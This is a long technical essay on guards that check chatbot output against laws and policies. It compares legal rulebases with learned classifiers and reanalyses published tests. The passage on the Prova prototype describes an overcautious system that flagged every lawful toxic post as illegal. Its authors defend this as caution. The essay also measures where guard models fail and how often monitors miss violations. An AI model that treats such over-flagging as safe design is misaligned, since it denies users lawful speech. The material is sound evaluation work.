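An ambiguous provision may have no correct program to compare a translation with, so Vernie and Grabmair compared translations with each other. They gave nine models from nine companies the text of ten EU provisions, without official guidance or case law. Each model turned each provision into a tree of logical conditions for deciding a yes-or-no question, such as whether the law prohibits a particular use of AI.

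The trees used different words for the same conditions, so a language model first matched conditions with the same meaning. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then compared the trees two at a time. For each pair, it looked for values that would make the two trees give different results.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a good example. It bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and it also mentions law enforcement. The wording leaves it unclear whether police use is exempt in general or only with lawfully acquired data. With four conditions that are each true or false, a simplified version of the two readings is:

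```
A:  prohibited = race and not ((labelling and lawful) or police)
B:  prohibited = race and not ((labelling or police) and lawful)
```

There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values, and the readings differ on two of them. In both combinations, the system infers race, the police use it, and the data was not lawfully acquired. Reading A allows this because police use is enough for the exception, while reading B prohibits it. Whether the system labels data doesn't affect the disagreement, so the method reports only the other three conditions. Four conditions are easy to check by hand, but thirty would have more than a billion combinations, so the method needs a solver.

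Claude Opus 4.6 then turned selected disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to judge. In the story for Article 5, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system is illegal under four of the formalizations and legal under four others. The ninth did not contain the point on which they differ. Legal commentators also disagree about the exception, so a better model would not settle the question. An operator has to choose a reading, or write both into the rulebase and return "cannot tell" when they conflict.

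About half of the 304 pairs of trees that overlapped enough to compare differed on at least one case. Some of these differences were clear mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can count as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance, or if the supplier claims to have negotiated it but cannot prove this. Kimi K2.5 required both conditions. The solver found a case that Kimi's version decided differently from two other versions, and the story for that case made the error easy to see.

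The comparison cannot detect an error when both models make the same one. For the same provision, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term. In the directive, advance drafting is only one situation in which the law assumes that a term was not negotiated. The solver reported no difference because both models had made this mistake.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

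Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that writes rules from a document and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy. The software splits it into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and logical rules. The software then merges variables with the same meaning, so two passages about the same fee use one name for it.

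The customer can check these rules before using them. The tool warns about contradictory rules and unused variables, and it shows each rule in simple English. It generates the English from templates because a language model might describe the rule wrongly. The customer can also write test questions with the expected results or have a solver generate tests.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models produce three translations of the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations disagree, the tool reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

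In an example from the paper, a visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether this is enough to enter a park in the low season. The chatbot says no. The ordinary price with the senior discount and tax is $35.75, but the policy lets visitors pay part of the fee with credits, which they can buy for less than face value. A visitor who buys $15 worth of credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total. The solver reports that the chatbot's answer is possible but does not follow from the policy, and it shows one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Opus 4.1 had accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

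This product tests whether a chatbot describes a policy correctly, not whether the reply itself breaks a law. It also approves only what it can prove, while the Prova prototypes let a message through unless they can prove a violation. This caution means that it fails to approve most valid statements. When An and colleagues tested it on 1,689 statements, it approved 169 of the 1,131 valid ones (15%) and 10 invalid ones.

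The paper reports this as 99.4% soundness, which is 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals. A tool that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. Of the answers the tool approved, 94.4% were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as an LLM judge with extended thinking, approved 622 valid answers and 49 invalid ones, so 92.7% of its approvals were right. It approved nearly five times as many invalid answers as Amazon's tool did. Amazon's tool could make sense for an insurer that can pass every unproven answer to an employee, but it would delay most replies of an ordinary chatbot.

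AWS has since added two functions for checking the rules. Customers can compare generated rules with the parts of the document they came from (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). In June, AWS announced that the system can also revise a policy by itself until the policy passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but a policy revised to pass one set of tests may still fail others. The customer should keep some tests back and run them only after the revision.

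### How to check a generated rulebase

A language model can still save a lawyer a lot of typing, as long as its rules stay inactive until somebody has checked them. Checking them in advance is easier for a chatbot than for the Discord prototype, where a user from any country may join at any time. A chatbot operator decides where to offer its service and can prepare the rules before launch. The operator should also give the model the current text of each law, which the 2025 prototype does not do.

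Software can do the first round of checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a generator whose output must pass automatic tests for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A language model then judges whether the meaning is right. For legal rules, the software should also look up every citation in the official code, which would have been enough to catch section 2244A.

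#### Expert review

A lawyer from the jurisdiction should then compare each rule with the law, preferably without having to read Prolog. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied how well people review changes to cloud access rules. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers' accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a precise summary of what each policy allows. Legal rules are a different subject, but the same idea is easy to apply. A template can turn the prototype's fact into a sentence that a lawyer could reject in seconds: "In the United States, every message with the label `sexual_harassment` is illegal under 18 U.S.C. § 2244A."

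#### Test cases for each rule

Every rule needs at least one case that it should catch and several that it should narrowly miss. For the Californian fact, a programmer might write:

| Labels | Location | Illegal under § 11411? |
|---|---|---|
| `extremist_symbols`, `symbolic_threat` | California | yes |
| `extremist_symbols` | California | no |
| `symbolic_threat` | California | no |
| `extremist_symbols`, `symbolic_threat` | Greece | no |

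The fact passes all four tests, although the statute is about symbols on physical property. The programmer took the expected results from the rule, so the tests repeat its mistake. A lawyer who started from the statute might instead write the test "A user sends another user a swastika and a threat in a private chat", with the expected result that section 11411 does not apply, and the prototype would fail it.

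A failed test does not show whether the rule or the tagger is at fault. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking documents against company policies, has a language model diagnose which is at fault before repairing either. In a compliance layer, a developer can find out more simply by rerunning the test with the correct tags entered by hand. If the verdict is still wrong, the mistake is in the rules.

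#### A second translation

The operator should also have at least two models from different companies translate the same law, then compare the results. For the `isIllegal` format, the comparison doesn't require a SAT solver. Each fact needs one or two labels and has no exceptions, so any violation in a longer list of labels comes from a single label or a pair in that list. With 54 labels, there are 1,485 cases to check (54 single labels and 1,431 pairs). A short program can run them through both rulebases and list every difference for the lawyer, whose decisions then become new test cases.

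Agreement between two translations makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the tax experiment, GPT-5 with the hand-written statutes gave 86 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if a direct calculation by the same model gave the same amount, 71 correct answers and 5 wrong ones remained. A lawyer therefore also has to read the rules on which the models agree.

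#### Source and date

Finally, each rule should carry a record of where it came from. The dates here are only examples:

```
rule_info(r17, source("California Penal Code 11411"),
          text_from(20260101), approved(20261205), review_by(20270601)).
```

The `text_from` date identifies the version of the law that the lawyer read. The legal check can ignore any rule without an `approved` date, and a daily search can find rules due for review. If California amends section 11411, the operator can find every rule that cites it and send those rules back to the lawyer before the amendment takes effect.

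## How accurate the published prototype was

Fillies and colleagues tested the 2025 prototype on 292 messages. It caught every illegal message, but it also classed every lawful toxic message as illegal. On these messages, the legal check did no better than a program that only detects toxic language.

### The test messages

The test set contained 24 punishable posts, 134 toxic but lawful posts and 134 harmless chat messages. The team ran all of them through the prototype as if someone in the European Union had just sent them.

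The toxic posts come from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, a German-language dataset. Its labels follow a 2008 EU Framework Decision that requires every member state to make incitement to hatred or violence a crime. The dataset's creators turned this law into a decision tree with two main questions:

1. Does the post refer to a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or to someone as a member of such a group?
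2. Does it incite hatred or violence against that group?

A post is punishable only if both answers are yes. A call to shoot left-wingers is not punishable under this scheme, because the law does not list political groups. "Refugees" is too general to count as a protected group. Contempt for a religion is not enough, since incitement requires a clear intent to influence other people.

Two paid laypeople applied the tree, and a lawyer labelled 101 of the posts as a check. They agreed reasonably well about groups and conduct, but less well about whether a post was punishable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 to 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A legal expert settled the annotators' disagreements.

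Volunteers almost certainly invented the posts, although Fillies and colleagues describe them as social media messages. The public repository for *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, which the 2025 paper links to, contains only made-up posts, because real ones could be traced to their writers. Nine volunteers tried to write posts inciting hatred against a list of groups, but by the dataset's labels, only about one post in seven succeeded. Many of the lawful posts are therefore near misses, which makes the test harder than one with ordinary insults.

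The harmless messages make the test easier. Fillies, Peikert and Paschke (2023) collected them from a public Discord chatroom for *Hateful Messages*. The 2025 paper says that teenagers wrote them, but most users gave no age. Nine said they were 14 to 17, and 19 said 18 to 25. More importantly, the chatroom was in English and the toxic posts are in German, so the test cannot show how the prototype treats harmless German messages about religion or migration. The German dataset includes 250 inoffensive tweets on such topics, which would have been a better comparison, but its creators did not publish them.

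### Rebuilding the results

The paper reports precision and recall for each class but no counts. The counts follow from the scores:

- Recall for punishable posts was 1.000, so the prototype classed all 24 as illegal.
- Recall for toxic but lawful posts was 0, so it classed none of them correctly. Precision for harmless messages was 1.000, so it classed none of them as harmless either. All 134 must have come out as illegal.
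- Precision for illegal posts was 0.143. With 24 correct verdicts, this means that the prototype classed 168 messages as illegal. The punishable and lawful toxic posts account for 158, so the other 10 were harmless.

| Messages | Classed as illegal | Classed as toxic but lawful | Classed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 punishable | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 134 toxic but lawful | 134 | 0 | 0 |
| 134 harmless | 10 | 0 | 124 |

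(The last row gives a recall of 0.925 for harmless messages, while the paper reports 0.926, so one of the published numbers may be slightly off.)

The rule "every toxic post is illegal" would have flagged exactly the 158 toxic posts. Its precision would have been 24/158 (0.152), slightly better than the prototype's 24/168 (0.143), and its recall would also have been perfect. This comparison favours the simple rule a little because it assumes someone already knows which posts are toxic. But a toxicity detector that wrongly flagged the same 10 harmless messages as the prototype would have matched its precision and recall exactly.

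One published average is wrong. Weighted recall multiplies each class's recall by the number of messages in that class, adds the results and divides by the total:

```
(24 × 1.000 + 134 × 0.000 + 134 × 0.926) / 292 = 0.507
```

The paper reports 0.902. Leaving out the toxic but lawful posts would give 0.937, so their omission does not explain the reported figure. Fillies and colleagues cite the 0.902 as a sign that the system prioritizes detection over precision. The correct figure means that the prototype put only about half of the messages in the right class.

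The perfect recall is also less certain than it looks, because it was measured on only 24 punishable posts. A system that misses 12% of such posts would still catch all 24 about one time in twenty.

### Toxicity in place of law

The legal check returned the same verdict for all 158 toxic posts. Its citations made it look like legal reasoning, but a user could not have learned from it which posts were illegal and which were merely offensive.

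Language models make a similar mistake without any rulebase. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) gave 150 of the invented posts to four models and asked whether each was criminal under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. Legal experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.79, while the best agreement between a model and the experts was 0.41.

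The researchers then named the wrong section in the prompt. One model, Command R+, had an agreement of 0.32 with the experts' labels when the prompt named section 130, and 0.41 when the prompt named section 1000, which does not exist. A model that applied the section in the prompt would have answered no every time, so its agreement would have been close to zero. Command R+ was apparently judging how hateful the posts were.

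Newer models still flag too much, as the German experiment on criminal insult and defamation showed. Gnadt and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models oversensitive, and cite research in which models with little such training classified hate speech better. Fillies and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result reflects model developers' policies, which also prohibit toxic speech that is lawful.

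### Where the mistake could have happened

Facts that are too broad are the most likely cause. The paper does not print the facts that the language models generated for the EU, but it reports that most generated facts contain underscores, so one tag is enough to trigger them. One of the EU facts might have looked like this:

```
isIllegal(hate_speech, religion, _, _, eu,
          "Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA").
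```

This fact makes every message with the tag `religion` illegal, including insults that fall short of incitement. Even if the tagger labelled every post correctly, the verdicts would still be wrong. A few facts like this would also explain why the prototype misjudged all 134 lawful posts, not just most.

The tags may also be too coarse for the legal test. A better fact would require both `religion` and `incitement`, but the two tags do not record whether the incitement is against the religious group. A post that mocks a religion and calls for violence against politicians could have both. The rule needs predicates that name the group:

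```
unlawful(M) :- targets(M, G), protected(G), incites(M, G).
```

Here, `G` must be the same group in all three conditions, which the prototype's fixed list of labels cannot express. The list also has no label for race or colour, although the Framework Decision protects groups defined by either. The method von Cossel describes comes closer, because models assess each element of the German offence separately.

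A third possibility is that the tagger applies labels too broadly. If it attaches `incitement` to any angry post, even a carefully written fact will match too often. This is plausible because Ludwig and colleagues found that models recognised calls for violence fairly well (a kappa of up to 0.68) but could hardly recognise incitement to hatred (0.05 at best).

Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct under national law. The Framework Decision sets only a minimum standard, and German law also protects "sections of the population", which can include refugees. A post that the dataset labels as lawful could therefore be a crime in Germany, or break a law on threats or insults. But for the prototype's precision to reach 0.5, 60 of the 134 posts labelled lawful would have to be illegal, so national law probably explains only part of the result.

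#### Logs that would separate the causes

The prototype already labels each legal violation in its answer and gives a citation, so the team could count how often each fact matched the 134 lawful posts. If three or four one-tag facts account for most of the matches, those facts are too broad.

The saved answers would also show how the team sorted the prototype's answers into three classes, which the paper does not explain. If the team counted any violation as illegal, including a purely ethical one, the published scores could look the same even with a working legal check.

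To separate the other causes, the team would need to log the tags for each message and the complete set of generated facts. It could then replace one part at a time and rerun the test:

| Tags | Facts | Likely cause if the lawful posts still come out as illegal |
|---|---|---|
| corrected by hand | generated by the models | facts too broad, or tags too coarse |
| from the tagger | written by a lawyer | tagger too generous, or tags too coarse |
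| corrected by hand | written by a lawyer | tags too coarse |

Producing the correct tags would take little new work, because the dataset's annotators already recorded which group each post mentions and whether it incites hatred or violence.

### Whether caution justifies the false alarms

Fillies and colleagues defend the result as intentional, because a system that protects children should be cautious. This defence has some merit, since a platform for children may reasonably hide all 134 lawful toxic posts, and missing a real threat can be much worse than deleting an insult.

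But the platform can hide those posts without calling them crimes. The ethical check exists for this purpose, and it protects children just as well. A false legal verdict only adds harm to the person who wrote the post, because the Discord prototype announces in the channel which law they supposedly broke.

The caution is also hard to find in the design. The paper mentions "conservative thresholds" but does not describe any, and in the printed rules a tag is either present or absent. The paper also suggests that the bias comes from how other companies trained their models. If so, it was not a deliberate choice, and the operator cannot easily adjust it.

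The false alarms would be more of a problem in an ordinary chat than in the test. In the Discord room that supplied the harmless messages, about 6.4% of messages were hateful. Among the abusive and insulting tweets in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, only 0.9% were punishable. If both rates applied to a chat of 1,000 messages, about 64 would be hateful, and probably no more than one of those would be punishable. At the error rates in the test, the prototype would delete all 64 as illegal, along with about 70 of the 936 other messages. More than half of the deleted messages would be harmless. (With only 10 false alarms to go on, the 70 could plausibly be anything from 40 to 120.)

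The test also doesn't cover most of the harms a child protection system is meant to detect. Its labels concern incitement to hatred, so the prototype's recall on grooming, sexual blackmail and encouragement of self-harm is unknown, although it has tags for them.

### What the test left out

The test could not measure the effect of age or chat context, because the 2025 legal check uses neither. It also treated the EU as a single place, so it did not test whether the prototype can give different verdicts on the same message in different countries. That ability is the main reason to have separate rules for each country.

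A small dataset suitable for that test already exists. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had three people trained in law or criminology judge 100 hateful English tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. All three considered 4 tweets prosecutable in Greece, 9 in Italy and 8 in the United Kingdom. The Italian law does not cover gender, so some tweets that attack women might be punishable in Greece or Britain but not in Italy. A prototype that treats all toxic speech as illegal would miss these differences.

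However, the labels would be a weak standard. The average kappa was only 0.19 for Greek law and just over 0.4 for the other two. One expert considered the political background of a tweet that called for mass deportation and a border wall, and found the tweet prosecutable, while the other two experts saw no clear racial motive. An operator testing a legal check would need to tell the experts more clearly how much context to consider.

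The results do not measure the ethical check on its own. If both the ethical and legal checks had worked, the prototype would have classed the 134 lawful posts as "toxic but lawful". It classed all of them as illegal, so the scores do not show whether the ethical check flagged them. The test also did not cover Holocaust denial as such, because the dataset's decision tree has no question about it.

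The test used only messages written by people. The volunteers were trying to be hateful, whereas a chatbot can deny the Holocaust in calm language, as Grok did. The prototype caught all 24 openly hostile posts, but it may not do as well on a chatbot's replies. To measure its recall on those, an operator would need real questions and replies, including polite falsehoods and quotations, labeled by lawyers in each country the operator serves.

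## How rules compare with learned classifiers

A learned classifier outputs the verdict directly, without a rulebase. The main kinds differ in where the policy is stored, which determines how much work it takes to update them when the law changes.

| Approach | Where the policy is | To add a rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed categories | In the training data | Retrain the model | A harm category |
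| Guard model that reads a policy | In the prompt | Edit the text | A verdict, sometimes with the number of the broken rule |
| LLM judge | In the prompt | Edit the text | A verdict, often with written reasons |
| Tagger and rulebase | In the rules | Write the rule, and a new tag if none fits | A verdict with the rule and the facts behind it |

A guard model is usually small and trained for this one task, while an LLM judge is a general model that the operator prompts.

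Few studies directly compare the accuracy of rules and learned classifiers, and their results are mixed. PL-Guard let through fewer unsafe replies than an LLM judge but restricted more safe ones. In von Cossel's tests, the same language models were far more precise with a rule tree than without it. But only about one in seven of the posts that the 2025 Prova prototype classed as illegal were actually illegal.

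### Laws outside the fixed categories

Meta's Llama Guard models are typical classifiers with fixed categories. They are fast, but they may miss every violation of a law that matches none of their categories. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on examples derived from more than 150 laws, professional codes and company policies. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.62 to 0.66 on social media rules, but only 0.05 on the EU's AI Act and 0.06 on the GDPR.

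An upgrade can make coverage worse. The older Llama Guard 2 scored higher on the same two laws, at 0.48 and 0.64. The best scores of any model were 0.68 for the AI Act and 0.82 for the GDPR. Language models wrote the test examples, so scores may differ in real chats.

An operator's own norms are even further from the usual categories. A school may not want its assistant to edit students' essays, but a classifier trained on violence and hate is not trained to flag those edits. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 300 such policies for chatbots in 30 industries. It then asked six models, which had not been shown the policies, for things the policies forbid. An LLM judge found clear violations in 10% to 19% of the replies, depending on the model. A general moderation model marked at most 0.4% of the replies as unsafe.

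Another option is to train a guard on the law itself. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on invented cases about the AI Act and the GDPR. It classified 66.9% of the AI Act cases and 77.3% of the GDPR cases correctly. Llama Guard 3 scored about 48% on each, slightly worse than chance, since half the cases were violations. However, DeepSeek-V3.1, which had written the cases, got only 59% and 64% right, so some of the labels may be doubtful.

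*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher average of 88.3% for a model trained on cases under the GDPR, the AI Act and HIPAA, the American health privacy law. But about 78% of the GDPR cases were violations, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would have done well on them. On the *Safety Compliance* test, a version of this model scored 57% for the AI Act and 63% for the GDPR. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard trained on one set of cases under a law will recognise violations of that law in another set.

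A rulebase has gaps too, because it covers only what somebody has written down. For von Cossel's test, a legal researcher drew up the rule tree for a single subsection of the German Criminal Code, and refining it on about 50 cases took another four to five hours of expert work. A large rulebase would therefore take many hours of work before it could be used. But its gaps are easier to find than a classifier's. An operator can search the rulebase for a law and see that it is missing, whereas Llama Guard's weakness on the GDPR shows up only in testing.

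### Does the verdict follow the policy?

Some guards, such as DynaGuard, read the policy at run time as a list of rules supplied with the conversation. Editing a sentence in that list is enough to change a rule only if the guard's verdict depends on the list.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models follow the rules they are given by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the list. The correct verdict then became "safe". The larger DynaGuard model changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of these cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard had apparently learned which conversations look bad, and often judged them unsafe even when the policy allowed them.

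The order of the rules also mattered. Shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the policy's meaning stayed the same. In a rulebase, the order of the legal facts doesn't affect the verdict. If an operator deletes the only fact that bans something, the legal check will certainly stop reporting it.

Li and colleagues designed LPG to fix this without the delay of written reasoning. The model first identifies what the user wants, then which rules are relevant. It does both in ten internal steps that produce no text, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Its training data included many different lists of rules so that it could not simply memorise one.

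The table shows how LPG performed on two collections of policies and conversations. For the second, the researchers shuffled the rules and added cases with the violated rule removed. The times are averages on an Nvidia A100 chip.

| Model | Accuracy on GuardSet-X | Accuracy on altered DynaBench | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 |
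| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 |

LPG was more accurate than the reasoning model and about eleven times faster. But its lead over DynaGuard comes almost entirely from GuardSet-X, which also supplied some of LPG's training examples. On the altered DynaBench, which tests whether a guard follows the policy, LPG and DynaGuard scored nearly the same.

A rulebase would add little to these times. The Prova-based checkers for data transfers, which didn't use a language model, took 0.85 seconds for six whole scenarios. In a chat system, most of the delay would come from the tagger, which is a language model.

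Larger LLM judges apply a policy better than these small guards, but people don't always agree with their verdicts. Varshney and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of two people on a small sample of difficult conversations. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73, but with GPT-4.1 at only 0.51.

### SCOPE

SCOPE, which Mazza and Levi presented in October 2026, is somewhere between a guard model and a rulebase. It turns a written policy into a program. A small language model answers narrow questions, each with a label and no reasoning. Ordinary functions do exact work such as counting words. Python code selects the text each question applies to and combines the answers into a verdict.

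Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program through repeated correction:

1. The first version has only one question, which is the whole policy.
2. The small model runs the program on examples that people have labelled. For each mistake, Claude works out whether a question or the code caused it, then revises that part.
3. Claude looks for new examples on which the program and the policy would disagree. Some test the program as a whole, while others test a single question.
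4. A separate instance of Claude labels each new example from the full policy, without seeing the intended label. The example joins the collection only if the two labels agree.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to eight rounds. The program that does best on the original, human-labelled examples wins.

After that, the small model and the code run without Claude.

#### Four tasks

Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks:

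- **Coaching.** An automated critic has accepted or rejected a short fitness message. The program must decide whether the critic was right, and for the right reason.
- **Escalation.** A customer service bot should pass a user to a person once the user has raised the same unresolved request three times. The program checks whether it did so at the right moment.
- **Plan.** A research agent has written a plan, somewhere in a log of about 45,000 characters. The plan may mention only tools that exist, must not spell out exact tool calls, and must end with a set marker.
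- **Tile-match.** A user mentions something on a financial dashboard. The program must pick out which tiles on the screen the user means, if any.

The table gives accuracy on held-out examples. For Tile-match, it gives the average overlap between the chosen tiles and the correct ones.

| Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano with the policy as a prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
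| GPT-5.4 nano with the best automatically tuned prompt | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the programs made for nano | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning and the whole policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning and the whole policy | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Splitting the policy helped the weakest model a great deal. It also brought DeepSeek's inexpensive model close to two frontier models from the first half of 2026, except on Coaching, where DeepSeek's model stayed well behind. The benefit shrinks as the model gets stronger. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search on the Coaching task ended with a single question, so rewording the policy worked better than splitting it.

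Running a SCOPE program on an inexpensive model cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't include the cost of Claude's work on the program, which an operator pays once per policy and again after each substantial change.

#### Verdicts that change between runs

A user who sends the same message twice should get the same verdict. Mazza and Levi ran each model five times on the Tile-match examples. With SCOPE, 5% to 7% of verdicts changed at least once, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5.

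This difference probably overstates the effect of splitting the policy. The frontier models reasoned before they answered and the small ones did not, so some of the small models' stability may come from leaving out the reasoning. Tile-match is also an unusually sensitive test, because adding or dropping one tile counts as a change. A rulebase always gives the same verdict for the same tags and attributes, but its tagger can return different tags for the same message.

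#### Python or logic

Mazza and Levi chose Python because, in their view, rule-based formats can't let one answer determine the next question, count things in the text, or repeat a check on passages chosen while the program runs.

That is true of checklists and of fixed logical formulas. It is also true of the 2025 Prova prototype's `isIllegal` facts, which can't hold a third condition or a user's age. But it isn't true of logic programming in general. The central rule of the Escalation task takes two lines of Prolog:

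```
warranted(C) :- request(C, R), findall(T, raises(C, T, R), Ts),
                length(Ts, N), N >= 3.
```

Conversation C warrants escalation if the user raises the same unresolved request R in at least three turns. `findall` collects those turns and `length` counts them. In Prova, the `raises` predicate could call a language model through Java, once for each turn. Prolog routinely makes later questions depend on earlier answers, because it checks a rule's second condition only if the first one succeeds.

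The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Mazza and Levi compared SCOPE with tuned prompts, a checklist, weighted rules and an automatic search for workflows, but not with a logic program.

Language models write Python well, and many more developers can maintain Python code than logic programs. Python also suits policies that involve splitting up long texts, such as the Plan task. But a program with loops and function calls is harder to check as a whole than a table of `isIllegal` facts, which is simple enough to compare exhaustively and have a lawyer review. Logic programs are better for laws with citations, dates and exceptions, and they can call Python for the rest.

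Neither form protects against a badly worded question. One draft program for the Escalation task counted a user's second message as a repeat, although the user had just learned that the missing parcel was marked as delivered. Under the policy, information that changes the situation starts a new matter, but the program's question defined such information too narrowly. The code then applied correct logic to a wrong answer, as a rulebase does with a wrong tag.

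### A thousand verdicts in under two seconds

An operator with many rules could also ask a model a separate question about each one. This used to be too slow for live chat. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, November 2026) presents a guard called VFM that answers 1,000 written questions about one conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds on an Nvidia H100.

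VFM saves time by processing the conversation only once. It attaches each question to the result separately, so each answer can depend on the conversation but not on the other questions. For each question, it returns the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "not applicable".

This design also removes two of the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found in DynaGuard. Shuffling the questions can't change an answer, and deleting a question removes only that question's verdict. On the original DynaBench, VFM had an F1 of 0.885 for finding conversations that broke a rule, compared with 0.731 for the larger DynaGuard. VFM ranked the broken rule first in 97.6% of those conversations.

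The F1 rose further, to 0.946, when VFM passed its three most suspicious rules to Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters. Gemma 4 alone, given all the rules, scored 0.922.

VFM was less accurate on rules it had not been trained on. After training on questions about the AI Act, the GDPR and an American rule for securities brokers, it answered 88.8% of new test questions on these laws correctly. Its accuracy was 77.7% on conversations about healthcare and payments, which involved two new sets of rules. An operator can add a question in seconds, but may need new training examples before VFM answers it accurately enough.

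The results on real conversations are more worrying. Pitis and colleagues tested VFM on 50 recorded calls about insurance benefits, in which an assistant had to follow steps such as asking for a reference number. VFM passed about a fifth of the real violations, mostly with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch few of these errors. The researchers recommend VFM for monitoring and for deciding what to escalate, but not as the only safeguard.

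#### MyCity's 2,000 rules

Pitis and colleagues also estimated how many rules apply to one real chatbot, New York City's MyCity, which advised small businesses. Reporters found in 2024 that its advice was sometimes illegal. For instance, it got the law wrong on whether employers may take their workers' tips and whether shops may refuse cash.

To make the estimate, Gemini 3 Pro listed the city, state and federal laws and other frameworks that could apply. One attempt produced 21, and repeated attempts produced 141 distinct ones. The model then listed the provisions in a random sample of 30 and found about 15 in each, which gives roughly 2,100 provisions in total (141 × 15). The count comes from a language model rather than a lawyer, and the jump from 21 to 141 shows how much it depends on the method. Still, even half that many provisions would be far too many to write rules for by hand in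 a few weeks.

At VFM's speed, 2,100 questions would take just under four seconds. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the model had a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation on each question, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per reply would be 1 − 0.999²¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. Most of the provisions are irrelevant to any given reply, so the layer should rule out as many as it can before asking the model about the rest. A rulebase can do this using facts such as the user's location and the date.

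#### What remains of the rulebase's explanation

An operator no longer needs a logic program to tell a user which norm a message broke. VFM gives a verdict for each written rule, LPG names the rule it classifies as broken, and SCOPE records every question, the text it applied to and the answer. This weakens what used to be a strong argument for rules, that a single "unsafe" from a classifier gives the user very little information.

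A rulebase can still explain why that norm applied. Its proof for Anna includes her location, the Greek ban and the absence of an exception. VFM treats every question separately, so it can't represent that one rule is an exception to another. It also uses "not applicable" both when a rule doesn't concern the conversation and when the conversation doesn't give enough information to judge it. A rulebase can distinguish these cases and should return "cannot tell" for the second.

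None of these systems explains how the words lead to the first label, and the proof for Anna starts from the tag. An LLM judge can describe how it interpreted the sentence, which may help a human reviewer, but the description may not match what produced the verdict.

### When a perfect guard can exist

Every guard described so far makes mistakes, and for some policies no engineering could prevent them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when a perfect guard is possible.

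In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a perfect guard is a program that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. The theorem assumes that the chatbot could produce any text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under this assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a text is forbidden.

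One direction is obvious, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard. The proof of the other direction turns a perfect guard into such an algorithm:

1. Take any text and ask whether the policy forbids it.
2. Run the chatbot on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces this text. By assumption, it eventually will.
3. Give the prompt and the text to the guard. A perfect guard blocks the text exactly when the policy forbids it, so its answer settles the question.

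If no algorithm can decide the policy, any guard for it must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only a finite number, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy.

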